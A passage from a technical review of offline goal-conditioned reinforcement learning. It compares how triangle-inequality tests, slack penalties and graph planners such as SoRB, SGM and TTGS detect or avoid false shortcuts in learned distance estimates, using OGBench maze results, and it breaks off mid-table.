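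The other half of the goals come from later in the same trajectory. For these, GTRL uses the larger of the one-step target and the product through a middle state, with the 0.7 expectile. These goals still over-represent lucky outcomes, so GTRL weights each one by the action's average value over its possible outcomes, divided by the value after the outcome that occurred. For example, a step from s to A with A as the goal gets a weight of ½.

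Chowdhury and colleagues keep the weights between ½ and 2 before rescaling them, which limits the correction for unlikely lucky outcomes. In OGBench's teleport mazes, a teleporter sends the agent to one of three exits at random. If the exits are equally likely, a goal within easy reach of only one exit should get a weight of about ⅓, but the limit raises it to ½.

In theory, with a table of values and idealised sampling, GTRL's values settle somewhere between those of the recorded behaviour and those of the luckiest route. GTRL is therefore never more optimistic than the transitive update under these conditions, but the theorem allows it to be just as optimistic.

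The table below gives average success rates in percent. In the stitch tasks, the agent may have to join up to eight short trajectories.

| Tasks | Transitive RL | GTRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teleport mazes | 32.5 | 42.2 | 38.0 (GCIVL) |
| Five stitch tasks | 9.8 | 35.2 | 24.8 (QRL) |
| Ten deterministic tasks | 55.2 | 72.7 | 53.5 (GCIQL) |

GTRL's smallest gain over Transitive RL is in the teleport mazes, the only group with the lucky routes described in the analysis. Removing goals drawn from other trajectories lowered scores by up to 60.6 points on deterministic tasks and up to 20.1 on stochastic ones. On these benchmarks, missing targets seem to do more harm than lucky routes. Some of the gains may also come from tuning, because Chowdhury and colleagues adjusted three of GTRL's settings for each task and left the other methods at existing defaults.

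Another ablation applied the 0.7 expectile to the one-step targets as well. Success fell by 40.2 points in the large humanoid maze and by about 9 points on each of two stochastic tasks. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the drops to the optimistic loss inflating values everywhere. The humanoid maze has no random outcomes, so the inflation there probably comes from the loss favouring estimation errors and the better of the recorded actions.

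GTRL still depends on one-step targets for pairs that no trajectory connects, so it loses its advantage of needing fewer rounds for the trips that most need stitching. In the large point maze with stitch data, QRL reached 84%, while no other method, including GTRL, exceeded 34%.

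## Triangle violations and slack measured in trained agents

Opryshko and colleagues counted triangle violations in HIQL, GCIQL and QRL, each trained on the short "stitch" recordings from OGBench's giant ant and humanoid mazes. They sampled a million triples of states from the whole dataset, then another million in which every distance estimate was below their planner's limit for a trusted short trip (12 or 24 steps, depending on the agent and maze). The table shows averages over eight training runs, with violation sizes in steps.

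| Agent and maze | Violation rate, all triples | Average size | Violation rate, short distances | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL, humanoid | 0.2% | 585.7 | 13.4% | 3.1 |
| HIQL, ant | 1.3% | 587.8 | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, humanoid | 0.4% | 575.6 | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, ant | 5.6% | 574.9 | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| QRL, humanoid | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| QRL, ant | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

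QRL's quasimetric network cannot violate the triangle inequality, so its measured violations of one or two thousandths of a step are probably rounding errors. HIQL and GCIQL use ordinary networks, and their figures need more interpretation.

### Violations of almost 600 steps

The conversion from values to distances can produce these violations from tiny errors in value. The OGBench settings of Park and colleagues use γ = 0.995 for these mazes, so values run from 0 down to −200. A goal 500 steps away has a value of −183.7, a goal 1,000 steps away −198.7 and a goal 1,500 steps away −199.9. Opryshko and colleagues clip values at −199.999, which corresponds to 2,435 steps. Distances of 1,500 and 2,435 steps therefore differ in value by only about 0.1, and any network output below the clipping point is converted to 2,435 steps.

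If the direct estimate is at this cap and the two legs add up to 1,855 steps, the violation is 580 steps. That is close to the measured averages, yet raising the direct value by 0.017 would remove it. The discount may instead have been 0.99, which better fits the training goals Opryshko and colleagues describe, about 100 steps ahead on average. The cap would then be 1,145 steps, and a 580-step violation at the cap would correspond to a value error of 0.34 on a scale of 100, which is still very small.

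The averages suggest that the cap is responsible, because they lie within 13 steps of one another across two agents and two mazes, even though the violation rate varies from 0.2% to 5.6%. They would probably differ more if each network made its own kind of error. But Opryshko and colleagues do not report how many violations have a direct estimate at the cap, and some could be serious. If the legs total 300 steps and the direct estimate is 880, the violation is again 580 steps, but the two corresponding values differ by 42 units out of 200. In that case, either the direct estimate is too high or at least one of the legs is a false shortcut.

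The cap also hides violations among the longest trips, since no direct estimate can exceed it. A low violation rate among all triples is therefore weak evidence that estimates of long distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

### Violations among short distances

When all three estimates are short, more triples violate the inequality, but only by 1 to 3 steps on average. Nearby states have little true slack, so an error of a step or two is enough to violate it. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that violations this small do not materially distort planning.

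The violations are small partly because the choice of triples limits their size. Every distance is at least 1 step, so no violation can exceed 10 steps when distances are capped at 12, or 22 when they are capped at 24. Three independent random numbers between 1 and 24 would violate the inequality 14.6% of the time, by 5.5 steps on average. HIQL's estimates in the humanoid maze violate it 13.4% of the time, by 3.1 steps. Those estimates are not random, however, since a planner that uses them raises HIQL's success in that maze from 4% to 78%. The violation rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful the estimates are.

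The sample also leaves out triples with two short legs and a long direct estimate, which are the most likely to expose a false shortcut. In the folded corridor with a limit of 5 steps, the false estimate of 2 steps from state 0 to state 10 would never enter the sample, because every other state is at least 5 steps from one of the two ends. A better sample would require short legs but allow a direct estimate of any length. Opryshko and colleagues report no figures for such a sample.

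### Consistent distances with weak control

QRL has almost no triangle violations, yet on its own it reached the goal in only 2.0% of attempts in the giant ant maze. When the planner supplied nearby subgoals, with the distance network and policy unchanged, success rose to 52.2% (standard deviation 23.6 points between training runs). QRL's estimates of short distances were therefore good enough for planning, and its policy could often follow the plan.

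It is less clear why the policy failed without the planner. In OGBench's version of QRL, as Park and colleagues describe it, a second model predicts the embedding of the next state for each action. Training then favours actions whose predicted next state is close to the goal, while keeping the policy near the recorded actions. The right action is harder to pick out when the goal is far away, as in the HIQL paper's example of an agent on a line. The policy could fail because the long distances contain false shortcuts, or because they are roughly right but too imprecise for choosing actions. The planner's success doesn't show which explanation is correct, since the planner relies mainly on estimates of short distances.

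In the humanoid maze, subgoals barely helped QRL, which went from 0.5% to 4.1%. GCIQL stayed at 0.2%, and Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to a policy that is unreliable even over short distances. HIQL did far better than both, although it had the highest rate of short-distance violations.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested control more directly in the giant ant maze. They picked goals *n* steps ahead on an expert's trajectory, so a route of *n* steps was known to exist, and gave each agent 1.5*n* steps to get there. Success still fell as *n* grew. An informal inspection of failed runs with the planner found that the policy had usually got stuck or overshot near a subgoal, rather than the planner having chosen an impossible route. This is a good reason not to treat a low success rate as a count of false shortcuts.

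### Slack as a penalty on lucky subgoals

Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, use the triangle inequality during training instead of testing for violations afterwards. They start from HIQL, whose upper policy learns from recorded trajectories to propose subgoals. Given a state s and a goal g, it learns to propose the state w that the recorded agent reached 25 steps after s, and training gives more weight to examples where w has a much higher value than s. In a maze with a random teleporter, this weighting favors lucky outcomes. If the teleporter once dropped the agent next to the goal, the landing site looks like an excellent subgoal, although the agent can't choose to land there.

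NFTR lowers the weight of such subgoals according to their triangle slack:

weight = exp( α[V(w,g) − V(s,g)] − κ[d(s,w) + d(w,g) − d(s,g)] ).

Here α is 3, and κ, the strength of the slack penalty, ranges from 0 to 5. The distances come from a separate metric residual network. It learns to place states from the same trajectory closer together than states from different trajectories, and a second training term limits how much the distance to a goal can fall in one recorded step.

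Since this network cannot violate the triangle inequality, the slack is never negative and can only reduce the weight. Slack computed from HIQL's own values could be negative, which is a triangle violation. The formula would then raise the weight of a subgoal that may depend on a false shortcut. Bao and colleagues avoid this by making violations impossible, so NFTR cannot use them as a warning.

The penalty can lower the weight of a risky jump even when the distances are true. Suppose a jump from s lands one step from the goal half the time and in a pit with no exit the other half, while a safe path to the goal takes 30 steps. At γ = 0.99, the distance to the landing site is 70 steps, so the route through the jump is 71 steps long and its slack is 71 − 30 = 41 steps. NFTR's distances count each step as about 0.01, so at κ = 1 the penalty multiplies the weight by exp(−0.41), lowering it by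 about a third. If there were no safe path, the direct distance would also be 71 steps, so the slack would be zero and the jump would keep its full weight. This is sensible because the agent would have no better option.

The penalty can also fall on subgoals that lie on the only route. In the earlier teleporter example, the agent lands at A or B with equal probability and can reach the goal from either. Both have positive slack, and at κ = 1 each gets roughly half its former weight. Slack penalises any subgoal that the agent cannot count on reaching, whether landing there is good or bad luck. Bao and colleagues write that positive slack implies a subgoal is off the optimal path, but this example shows that the implication fails when outcomes are random.

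Bao and colleagues also compared ways of using the learned distance. Averaged over four teleport datasets, weighting by value alone gave 44.5% success, adding a bonus for progress towards the goal, d(s,g) − d(w,g), gave 44.0%, and subtracting the slack gave 47.9%. They attribute the improvement to the fact that the slack penalty can never become a bonus. There may be a simpler explanation. Minus the slack equals the progress bonus minus d(s,w), so if the coefficients match, subtracting the slack only adds a penalty for subgoals that are hard to reach from s.

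### How much the slack penalty adds

NFTR also changes how HIQL's upper policy represents likely subgoals, and this change matters more. HIQL uses a single bell curve, so if recorded trajectories pass an obstacle on both sides, the curve's centre can fall inside the obstacle. NFTR instead uses a normalizing flow, a network that can represent several separate clusters of subgoals. Without any slack penalty, this raised success by 8.9 to 37.1 points on five tasks.

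The next table gives success rates in percent on the four teleport tasks, averaged over eight training runs, as the weighting varies and the flow stays fixed.

| Weighting | Ant, navigate | Ant, stitch | Point, navigate | Point, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 49.8 | 40.2 | 48.8 | 39.3 |
| Slack from an untrained distance network | 50.0 | 42.1 | 49.9 | 41.5 |
| Full version, with a trained distance network | 52.0 | 44.0 | 53.8 | 41.7 |

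The full version gains 2.2 to 5.0 points over using value alone. But on the last task Bao and colleagues set κ to zero, so the 2.4-point gain there cannot come from the penalty. It may be chance or a side effect of training the distance network alongside the rest.

The untrained network achieves about 40% of the average gain, probably because a random network still gives similar embeddings to similar inputs. Its slack then roughly measures how far a subgoal is from the straight line between the start and the goal, and a teleporter often lands the agent well off that line.

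Bao and colleagues also varied κ on 13 tasks while training the distance network throughout, which isolates the penalty's effect better. For the ant on the navigate data, success rose from 49.9% at κ = 0 to 52.0% at κ = 1, a small but clear gain because the standard deviations between runs were below one point. On the stitch data, the ant's gain of 2.9 points is within the noise. The rolling point on the navigate data scored between 47% and 49% at four of the five settings and 53.8% at κ = 2. That is 5.6 points above its score at κ = 0, or about 2.3 standard errors, without correcting for the choice of the best setting.

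On four of the 13 tasks, all with stitch data, κ = 0 gave the highest average: the point maze with a teleporter, the medium point maze, and the medium and large ant mazes. In the medium ant maze, success fell from 81.0% at κ = 0 to 31.0% at κ = 5. The harm on these stitching tasks may come from the distance network's training, which treats states from different trajectories as far apart. When the goal comes from another trajectory, the slack therefore depends on the difference between two large and unreliable distances.

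The largest gain occurred in a task without a teleporter, in which a robot arm moves a single cube. Success rose from 22.2% at κ = 0 to 47.1% at κ = 2. Bao and colleagues suggest that slack filters out subgoals affected by observation noise in such tasks, but according to Park and colleagues, the noise in these recordings was added to the robot's actions, not its observations. It is unclear why the penalty helps so much here.

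### Slack and repeatability

Bao and colleagues tested separately whether slack identifies lucky transitions, since higher success does not prove that it does. They took recorded transitions of 25 steps from the four teleport datasets, reset the simulator to the starting state and replayed the same actions many times. The endpoints spread by less than 0.02 units of maze distance for ordinary transitions and by about 15 units for transitions through a teleporter. This spread gives each transition a label that does not depend on any learned value.

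On all four datasets, unrepeatable transitions tended to have more slack than repeatable ones. The association was strongest for subgoals that appeared close. Among these, a randomly chosen unrepeatable transition had more slack than a randomly chosen repeatable one 78% of the time on one navigate dataset and 81% on the other (chance is 50%). When the penalty was active, teleport subgoals received 31% to 34% less weight than ordinary subgoals with the same gain in value.

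Slack would work much less well as an alarm. Teleports were 1.77 to 2.70 times as common in the tenth of transitions with the most slack as in all transitions, so a rule that flagged this tenth would catch only 18% to 27% of teleports. The rule's precision, the share of flagged transitions that are teleports, depends on how common teleports are overall, which Bao and colleagues do not report.

### Why slack cannot expose a false shortcut

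Large slack can mean that the detour is long or that the direct distance is underestimated, and it is impossible to tell which from the slack alone. In the folded corridor, the true slack for going from state 0 to state 10 through state 5 is zero. If the direct distance is estimated as 2 instead of 10, the slack becomes 8, and the penalty applies to state 5 even though it is a good subgoal.

A quasimetric network makes the problem worse when the false shortcut is one of the legs. If the network falsely estimates 2 steps from state 0 to state 10, the triangle inequality limits its estimate from state 0 to state 9 to at most 3 steps. At that limit, the route through state 10 has zero slack (2 + 1 − 3 = 0) and the route through state 5 has a slack of 6 (5 + 4 − 3 = 6), so the penalty would favour the route through the wall.

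NFTR has some protection against this because its upper policy only imitates subgoals that a recorded agent reached 25 steps later. If no recording crosses the wall, no training example includes a subgoal that requires crossing it. A false shortcut can still distort the weights of the genuine subgoals. The replay test doesn't address this problem because it tests whether slack detects real transitions that the agent can't repeat, and a false shortcut through the corridor's wall is a transition that never happened.

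### Precision and recall

No study discussed here, including those by Opryshko and colleagues and Bao and colleagues, measures how well triangle tests find false shortcuts. Such a measurement would need the true distance for every pair of states, a definition of a false shortcut (for example, an estimate below half the true distance), and a rule that turns violated triples into a list of suspect estimates. Researchers could do this in MountainCar, where Wang and colleagues have computed the true distances. Without such a measurement, nobody can convert the violation rates in the first table into precision or recall.

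*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) reports such figures for a different diagnostic, local goal support. Dash trained small value networks in grid worlds and then followed the greedy policy from every cell to every goal. Local goal support is the share of cells next to the goal from which the policy's next move enters the goal. If it is zero, the policy cannot reach the goal from any other cell, because the last step must come from a neighbouring cell.

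Dash flagged every goal with local support of 0.5 or less and compared the flags with the agent's actual failures, defined as goals it reached from fewer than a quarter of starting cells. In 20 training runs on an 8-by-8 grid, 92.1% of flagged goals were failures (precision), and the rule flagged 92.9% of all failures (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was at least 0.881 in all five settings, including a larger grid and one with a bottleneck.

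These numbers are not a fair benchmark for triangle tests, because detecting failing goals is a different and easier task than detecting false shortcuts. Failing goals were common on the 8-by-8 grid, where the average success rate was only 44%, whereas false shortcuts may be a tiny fraction of millions of estimates. Local goal support also depends only on the policy's last step. In the folded corridor, the policy at state 9 correctly steps into goal 10, so the goal has full support even though an agent starting at state 0 or 1 never reaches it.

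Dash found the same kind of failure on a larger scale. Of the 7,760 combinations of training run and goal, 54% had a dominant trap, meaning a wrong state or loop that drew in at least half of the cells. Success in these cases averaged 7%. Even among goals with full local support, between 0.7% and 11.3% failed, depending on the setting. Measuring local support also requires a list of the goal's neighbours and the outcome of the policy's move from each one. This information is easy to get on a grid but hard to get for an ant with continuous joint angles.

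If an agent can act in its environment, it can also test a distance estimate by attempting the trip. In *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* (2020), whenever the agent fails to get from one waypoint to the next, it deletes that edge from its graph and plans again. This catches false shortcuts that don't violate the triangle inequality. It also deletes edges with correct distances when the policy fails to follow them, so a deleted edge doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong.

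## Experiments on graph planners with and without protection against false shortcuts

Triangle violations show that a value function contains errors, but not that a planner acts on them. Researchers can test for exploitation by removing one of a planner's protections, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged, and checking whether the plans start to fail.

### Why search favours the shorter estimate

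A shortest-path search always uses the shorter of two estimates for the same trip, as the transitive update does. In the folded corridor, it therefore sends an agent from state 1 to state 10 through state 0, because the estimates along that detour add up to only 3 steps, while the correct direct estimate is 9. The same preference produces successful stitching when the direct estimate is wrong.

Eysenbach and colleagues tried using planned routes in training, setting the target to the smaller of the network's distance estimate and the planned route's length. In early experiments this slowed learning and sometimes prevented it from converging. They suspect that individual distances became more accurate while the differences between actions did not. Taking the minimum would also have copied any false shortcuts into the targets, which could be part of the reason.

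### Search on the Replay Buffer

Search on the Replay Buffer (SoRB), a planner by Eysenbach and colleagues, has three protections against false shortcuts. First, it drops every edge whose estimated length exceeds a cutoff, which they set to 3 steps. Second, its network outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, with a last category for everything beyond a maximum. An ordinary network cannot output the infinite distance of an unreachable goal, but this one can put the probability in the last category. Third, SoRB trains three networks separately and combines their estimates, so a false shortcut in one has less effect.

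In the simulated house experiments, the agent sees a panoramic image and moves north, south, east or west. The planner reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while the success rates of four earlier methods fell quickly with distance.

Without the probabilities over step counts, SoRB did worse than a policy that acts at random. This is weak evidence about false shortcuts in particular, because the change probably made the distance estimates less accurate in general. The ensemble experiments test for them more directly. Using three networks instead of one raised success by 10% to 20% on goals at least 10 steps away, where a plan has more chances to include a bad edge. Taking the longest of the three estimates worked about as well as taking the average. When the three networks shared their image-processing layers to save time, their errors became highly correlated and the false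 shortcuts came back.

Success was also sensitive to the cutoff. If it was too low, the search found no route to the goal. If it was too high, the graph was more likely to include pairs of states whose distance the network had underestimated.

A comparison with Semi-Parametric Topological Memory (SPTM) also suggests that the distances are the weak spot. SPTM is an earlier planner that, like SoRB, searches a graph of stored images, but it learns its policy and distances differently. Giving SoRB the SPTM policy did not change its success rate, but SoRB's distances better predicted which trips the policy could complete, with an area under the precision-recall curve 22% higher than SPTM's.

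### Thin walls and Sparse Graphical Memory

*Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* tests SoRB in a real version of the folded corridor, a maze with thinned walls where the agent sees only its coordinates. SoRB kept its cutoff, its probabilities over step counts and an ensemble of three networks. It also had 400,000 steps to try out edges and delete those that failed, but it still reached only 28% of goals. The new method, Sparse Graphical Memory (SGM), reached 100% after the same number of steps.

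SGM keeps fewer states in the graph. It merges two states if they are interchangeable both as starting points and as goals, a condition called two-way consistency. This means that for every other state w, the distances from the two states to w differ by at most a threshold, and so do the distances from w to the two states. In the thin-walled maze, the threshold was 5 steps.

The paper proves that merging lengthens a route of k edges by at most 2k times the threshold. For ten edges and a threshold of 5, that allows 100 extra steps, so the guarantee is loose. A second part of the theorem compares the route with the true distances, but its bound adds k times the largest error in any estimate. A single false shortcut that is 8 steps too short makes that largest error at least 8.

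Two-way consistency is closely related to the triangle inequality. If the distances form a quasimetric, the largest difference in each condition equals the longer of the two distances between the states, so comparing them with other states adds nothing. With an ordinary network, the comparison can reveal contradictory estimates. Suppose the folded corridor's network estimates 2 steps between states 0 and 10 in both directions and gets every other distance right. State 1 is 1 step from state 0 and 9 steps from state 10, a difference of 8, so SGM does not merge states 0 and 10. If all the other estimates also fit a two-step passage through the wall, no difference exceeds 2, and SGM merges the two states even though the wall separates them.

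Even when the condition keeps two states separate, it does not remove the false edge between them. To remove such edges, SGM also limits each state to its nearest few successors, then sends the agent to random goals and deletes any edge the agent fails to follow (cleanup). The next table shows success rates in percent before and after a million steps of cleanup in SafetyGym, a maze that the agent sees through a camera.

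| How the planner chooses which states to keep | Without cleanup | With cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.2 | 64.6 |
| Merge states that look alike | 31.8 | 77.0 |
| Merge states interchangeable as goals | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Merge states interchangeable as starting points | 28.7 | 86.8 |
| Merge states interchangeable as both | 38.2 | 92.9 |

Cleanup adds between 33 and 58 points, whichever rule the planner uses. Choosing states by two-way consistency instead of at random adds only 7 points without cleanup but 28 with it. A random choice also gives a small graph, but it can drop a rarely visited passage that every route needs. Part of the gain from cleanup may come from deleting correct edges that the policy can't follow.

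The clearest example of exploitation comes from ViZDoom, a larger maze with camera images and repeated wall textures. *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* shows a plan whose waypoints are close together until the route jumps between two identical-looking walls in different parts of the maze. SGM reduces such errors by comparing short sequences of images instead of single ones and taking the longest of up to 25 distance estimates, but some remain. Raising cleanup from 54,000 to 114,000 steps increased overall success from 55.3% to 60.7%, while success on the most distant goals stayed at 26.0%.

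### Subgoals that are not real states

A graph planner can choose only states that the agent has already visited. In *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) studied a planner that can invent its own subgoals. Their value function predicts how close the policy will get to a subgoal within a given number of steps. The planner adjusts a sequence of subgoals until every hop looks feasible.

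A planner that uses three 64-by-64-pixel images as subgoals has more than 10,000 numbers to adjust. Very few settings of those numbers look like a real scene, and the value function is reliable only for images like those in its training data. Nasiriany and colleagues report that optimising the pixels directly produced invalid subgoals and that the agent failed its tasks. Their method, LEAP (Latent Embeddings for Abstracted Planning), instead searches over the compressed codes of a model trained on real images, and penalises codes to which the model assigns low probability. With this protection, the agent could complete the tasks.

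In the LEAP experiments, judging a plan by its worst hop also worked better than adding up all the hops. A plan with one impossible hop can still have a good total if the other hops are easy. But LEAP's penalty tests only whether a subgoal looks like a real state. The far side of a thin wall is a real state, so the penalty would not remove a false shortcut that leads there.

### Local optima in learned values

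Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, looked for local optima, where the agent gets stuck. A local optimum is a non-goal state with a higher value than every other state the agent can reach in one step. They prove that optimal values have no local optima, so any that appear are learning errors.

State 0 of the folded corridor, where the greedy agent pushes against the wall, is a local optimum for goal 10. The nearest state with a better estimate is state 9, so a planner has to look nine steps ahead to escape. In most of the environments that Bagatella and Martius tested, failed runs contained more local optima than successful ones. They estimated these counts by sampling, so the counts are noisy.

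The next experiment compared three ways to use the same learned values. The actor follows a trained policy, which in effect looks one step ahead. The lookahead planner uses a learned model of the environment to search 10 or 15 steps ahead. The graph version does the same search but replaces each long-distance value with a combination of short-distance values along a path through stored states. The table gives success rates in percent.

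| Task | Actor | Lookahead | Lookahead with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 14.4 | 30.1 | 70.5 |
| Pressing buttons in order | 26.7 | 23.2 | 41.0 |
| Pushing an object | 8.3 | 69.3 | 64.7 |
| Kitchen | 11.0 | 37.9 | 36.5 |

The graph helped on the two tasks that need long plans and made no clear difference on the others. Lookahead alone could escape small local optima, but not those that spanned more steps than it could search.

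The graph still depends on the short-distance estimates. Bagatella and Martius set the cutoff automatically, at the lowest edge length that still connects the agent to the goal. In the folded corridor with every state stored, the cutoff for the trip from 0 to 10 is 1 step, which removes the false edge of 2. If the graph contains only states 0, 3, 6, 9 and 10, the real route needs hops of 3 steps. The false edge connects start and goal at a cutoff of 2, so the rule keeps that edge and removes the hops of 3. Bagatella and Martius acknowledge that when data are sparse, the graph can reproduce errors in the values it is built on.

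### Test-Time Graph Search

The planner from Opryshko and colleagues, Test-Time Graph Search (TTGS), needs no further training and no trial runs. It searches a graph of 4,000 stored states, with distances from the agent's own values. An edge with an estimated length x below a threshold τ costs x. An edge of length τ or more costs

x · 1000^(x/τ).

With τ = 12, an 11-step edge has a weight of 11, a 12-step edge 12,000 and a 24-step edge 24 million. A chain of a thousand 11-step edges therefore has a lower total weight than a single 12-step edge. The search avoids long edges wherever a chain of short ones exists, even if the long edge looks like a much shorter route, but it can still use a long edge when there is no other route.

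TTGS computes the route once per episode. The agent then heads for the farthest waypoint it estimates to be within T steps, where T is usually twice τ. On the giant ant maze with stitch data, TTGS raised HIQL's success rate from 1.4% to 78.6%, with τ = 12 and T = 24. GCIQL's success rate rose from 0% to 32.7% in the same maze, and from 0% to 98.0% in the giant maze with a rolling point.

Opryshko and colleagues also ran TTGS with raw distances and no penalty. It did significantly worse on the stitching tasks, although they show this only as a chart. Raising the threshold τ from 12 to 24 with T fixed at 24 cut HIQL's success in the giant ant maze from 78.6% to 40.9%. In the humanoid maze, raising τ from 24 to 48 with T fixed at 96 made little difference (79.8% and 76.8%). Longer edges can fail because their distances are wrong or because the policy can't cover them, and the threshold experiments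 do not separate these two causes.

Another version removed every edge longer than τ, as SoRB does.

| Giant maze | Soft penalty, success (%) | Hard cutoff, success (%) | Episodes with no route under the cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stitch | 79 | 2 | 99 |
| Humanoid, stitch | 78 | 14 | 84 |
| Point, stitch | 81 | 66 | 25 |
| Humanoid, navigate | 85 | 57 | 47 |
| Ant, navigate | 66 | 67 | 11 |

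The hard cutoff failed mainly because it disconnected the graph. In the ant maze with stitch data, 99% of episodes had no route made only of short edges. The soft penalty's routes must therefore almost always have included an edge that the cutoff would have removed, yet the agent still reached the goal in 79% of attempts. So a long estimate is a poor reason to delete an edge when the data consist of short, separate trajectories, because some edges with long estimates are the only links between trajectories.

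*DHRL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) handles the same problem differently. Its planner keeps a hard cutoff, but if no route reaches the subgoal, it heads for the connected state closest to the subgoal.

Adding states helped TTGS, although it also created more pairs that could contain a false shortcut. In the giant ant maze with stitch data, increasing the number of states from 125 to 8,000 raised the number of ordered pairs from about 15,500 to 64 million and success from 29.2% to 81.1%. With a penalty on long edges, extra states mostly provide more short hops. SGM's experiments, by contrast, favour small graphs because the agent has to try the edges out.

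### Straight-line distances and the number of neighbours

The strongest evidence that a planner exploits false shortcuts comes from a comparison without learned distances. Opryshko and colleagues connected each stored state to its k nearest neighbours by the straight-line distance between body positions, ignoring walls. HIQL's policy then followed the shortest path through this graph. The table shows results on the giant mazes with stitch data.

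| Neighbours (k) | Humanoid, success (%) | Humanoid, no route (%) | Ant, success (%) | Ant, no route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 100 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 5 | 28.1 | 64 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 59.4 | 0 | 29.2 | 60 |
| 20 | 18.8 | 0 | 66.6 | 0 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 |

Going from 10 to 50 neighbours only adds edges, so every route the humanoid could follow before is still in the graph. Yet success falls from 59.4% to 3.2%, the same as HIQL without a planner. The search must be choosing worse routes because the new edges make them look shorter. Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts through the walls. The new edges are also longer, so some failures may come from hops that are too long for the policy.

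Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality exactly, so a triangle test on them would find no violations at any k, even in the settings where the plans almost always fail.

The soft penalty protects against much of this without information about the walls. With the same straight-line distances, TTGS reached 72.6% in the humanoid maze and 60.2% in the ant maze. Short straight hops between visited positions seldom cross a wall, so the penalty steers the search along the corridors, though thinner walls would weaken this protection.

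### The largest-hop ratio

Opryshko and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no trial run. They divide the estimated length of the longest hop on the planned route by the direct distance estimate from start to goal. A low ratio means the route consists of small steps, while a high ratio means at least one hop covers much of the distance, probably because the data contain few states in between.

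| Task (GCIQL) | Largest-hop ratio | Change in success with TTGS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 0.041 | +98.0 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0.080 | +32.7 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0.112 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 0.140 | +6.2 |
| Ant, medium maze | 0.207 | +23.5 |
| Point, medium maze | 0.217 | +25.8 |
| Drawers and windows | 0.458 | +2 |
| Three cubes | 0.470 | 0 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 0.620 | 0 |

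A threshold of about 0.4 separates the mazes from the robot-arm tasks. But there are only nine tasks, and Opryshko and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results. Among the mazes, the ratio is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. The giant humanoid maze has a low ratio but no gain, because GCIQL's policy is weak there.

The ratio also misses short false shortcuts. In the folded corridor, the planner sends an agent at state 3 back to state 0 and through the wall to state 10. The longest hop on this route is the false edge of 2 steps, and the direct estimate is 7, so the ratio is 0.29, too low to flag the route. In a longer corridor it would be lower. The trip from state 0 to state 10 would be flagged because it is a single hop with a ratio of 1, but a real two-step trip with no state in between would also have a ratio of 1.

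Opryshko and colleagues recommend trying TTGS whenever the ratio is low because, they argue, it falls back on the agent's own behaviour if it cannot help. In one case in their full results, however, QRL's success fell from 62.0% to 40.1% with TTGS. This was in the medium ant maze with stitch data, where GCIQL gained 23.5 points.

### What each protection tests

The protections use different evidence, so they catch different errors. For example, a network might estimate that two points on opposite sides of a wall are 2 steps apart, while all its other estimates are consistent with a real passage there.

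| Protection | What it tests | Effect on this false shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff or penalty on long edges | Estimated length | None, because the estimate is short |
| Ensemble | Agreement between separately trained networks | Catches it if the other networks do not share the error |
| Two-way consistency | Whether two states are interchangeable | None, and it may merge the two sides of the wall |
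| LEAP's penalty | Whether a subgoal looks like a real state | None, because both ends are real |
| Cleanup | Whether the agent arrives when it tries | Catches it |

An ensemble can catch the error because the other networks provide separate estimates. These estimates are not fully independent, since all the networks learn from the same data and see the same coordinates or images, and SoRB failed in the thin-walled maze despite its ensemble. Trying the edge out is the only protection in the table that gets new information from the environment.

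Cleanup also deletes correct edges, especially when plans are long. If the policy completes a correct hop 90% of the time, the chance of finishing a 20-hop plan without a failure is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A rule that deletes an edge after one failure would then remove correct edges from most plans of this length. Requiring several failures before deletion would protect these edges but take more trial runs.

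Lee and colleagues found that learning from a weak policy's failed attempts makes the network overestimate distances. They therefore train a second network for the graph, using only goals that the agent reached, and keep the failures for training the policy. This removes the bias from failures, but a failed attempt to cross a wall no longer increases the graph's distance estimate.

An offline planner can't learn from trial runs before it acts, but it could react when a plan goes wrong. Opryshko and colleagues tested a version of TTGS that recalculates the route whenever the agent strays too far from its subgoal. It uses the same distances each time, so a false shortcut still appears as short as before. In the giant humanoid maze with stitch data, it replanned in 98% of episodes, and success fell from 78% to 33%. The researchers attribute drops like this to the agent switching back and forth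 between routes.

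## Benchmark results under random outcomes and disconnected data

Random outcomes and datasets of short, separate trajectories are especially likely to give an agent false shortcuts. If quasimetric networks protect against these errors, agents that use these networks should have an advantage in both situations. OGBench has tasks for each.

### Teleport mazes

In OGBench's teleport maze, an agent that steps into either of two entrances comes out at one of three exits, each equally likely. Some exits can lie in a dead zone from which the agent cannot reach the goal. QRL lets a recorded transition limit a distance even if the transition happened by luck, so it should put all three exits about one step from an entrance. If the agent cannot get back from two of the exits, the correct distance from an entrance to the third is 110 steps at γ = 0.99.

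*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for many agents in this maze, some of which are shown below as success rates in percent. QRL and TMD (Temporal Metric Distillation) have quasimetric networks, while HIQL and GCIQL have ordinary ones. Myers, Zheng and colleagues designed TMD to cope with random outcomes (*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, 2025).

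| Teleport maze | QRL | TMD | HIQL | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 4 | 28 | 18 | 24 |
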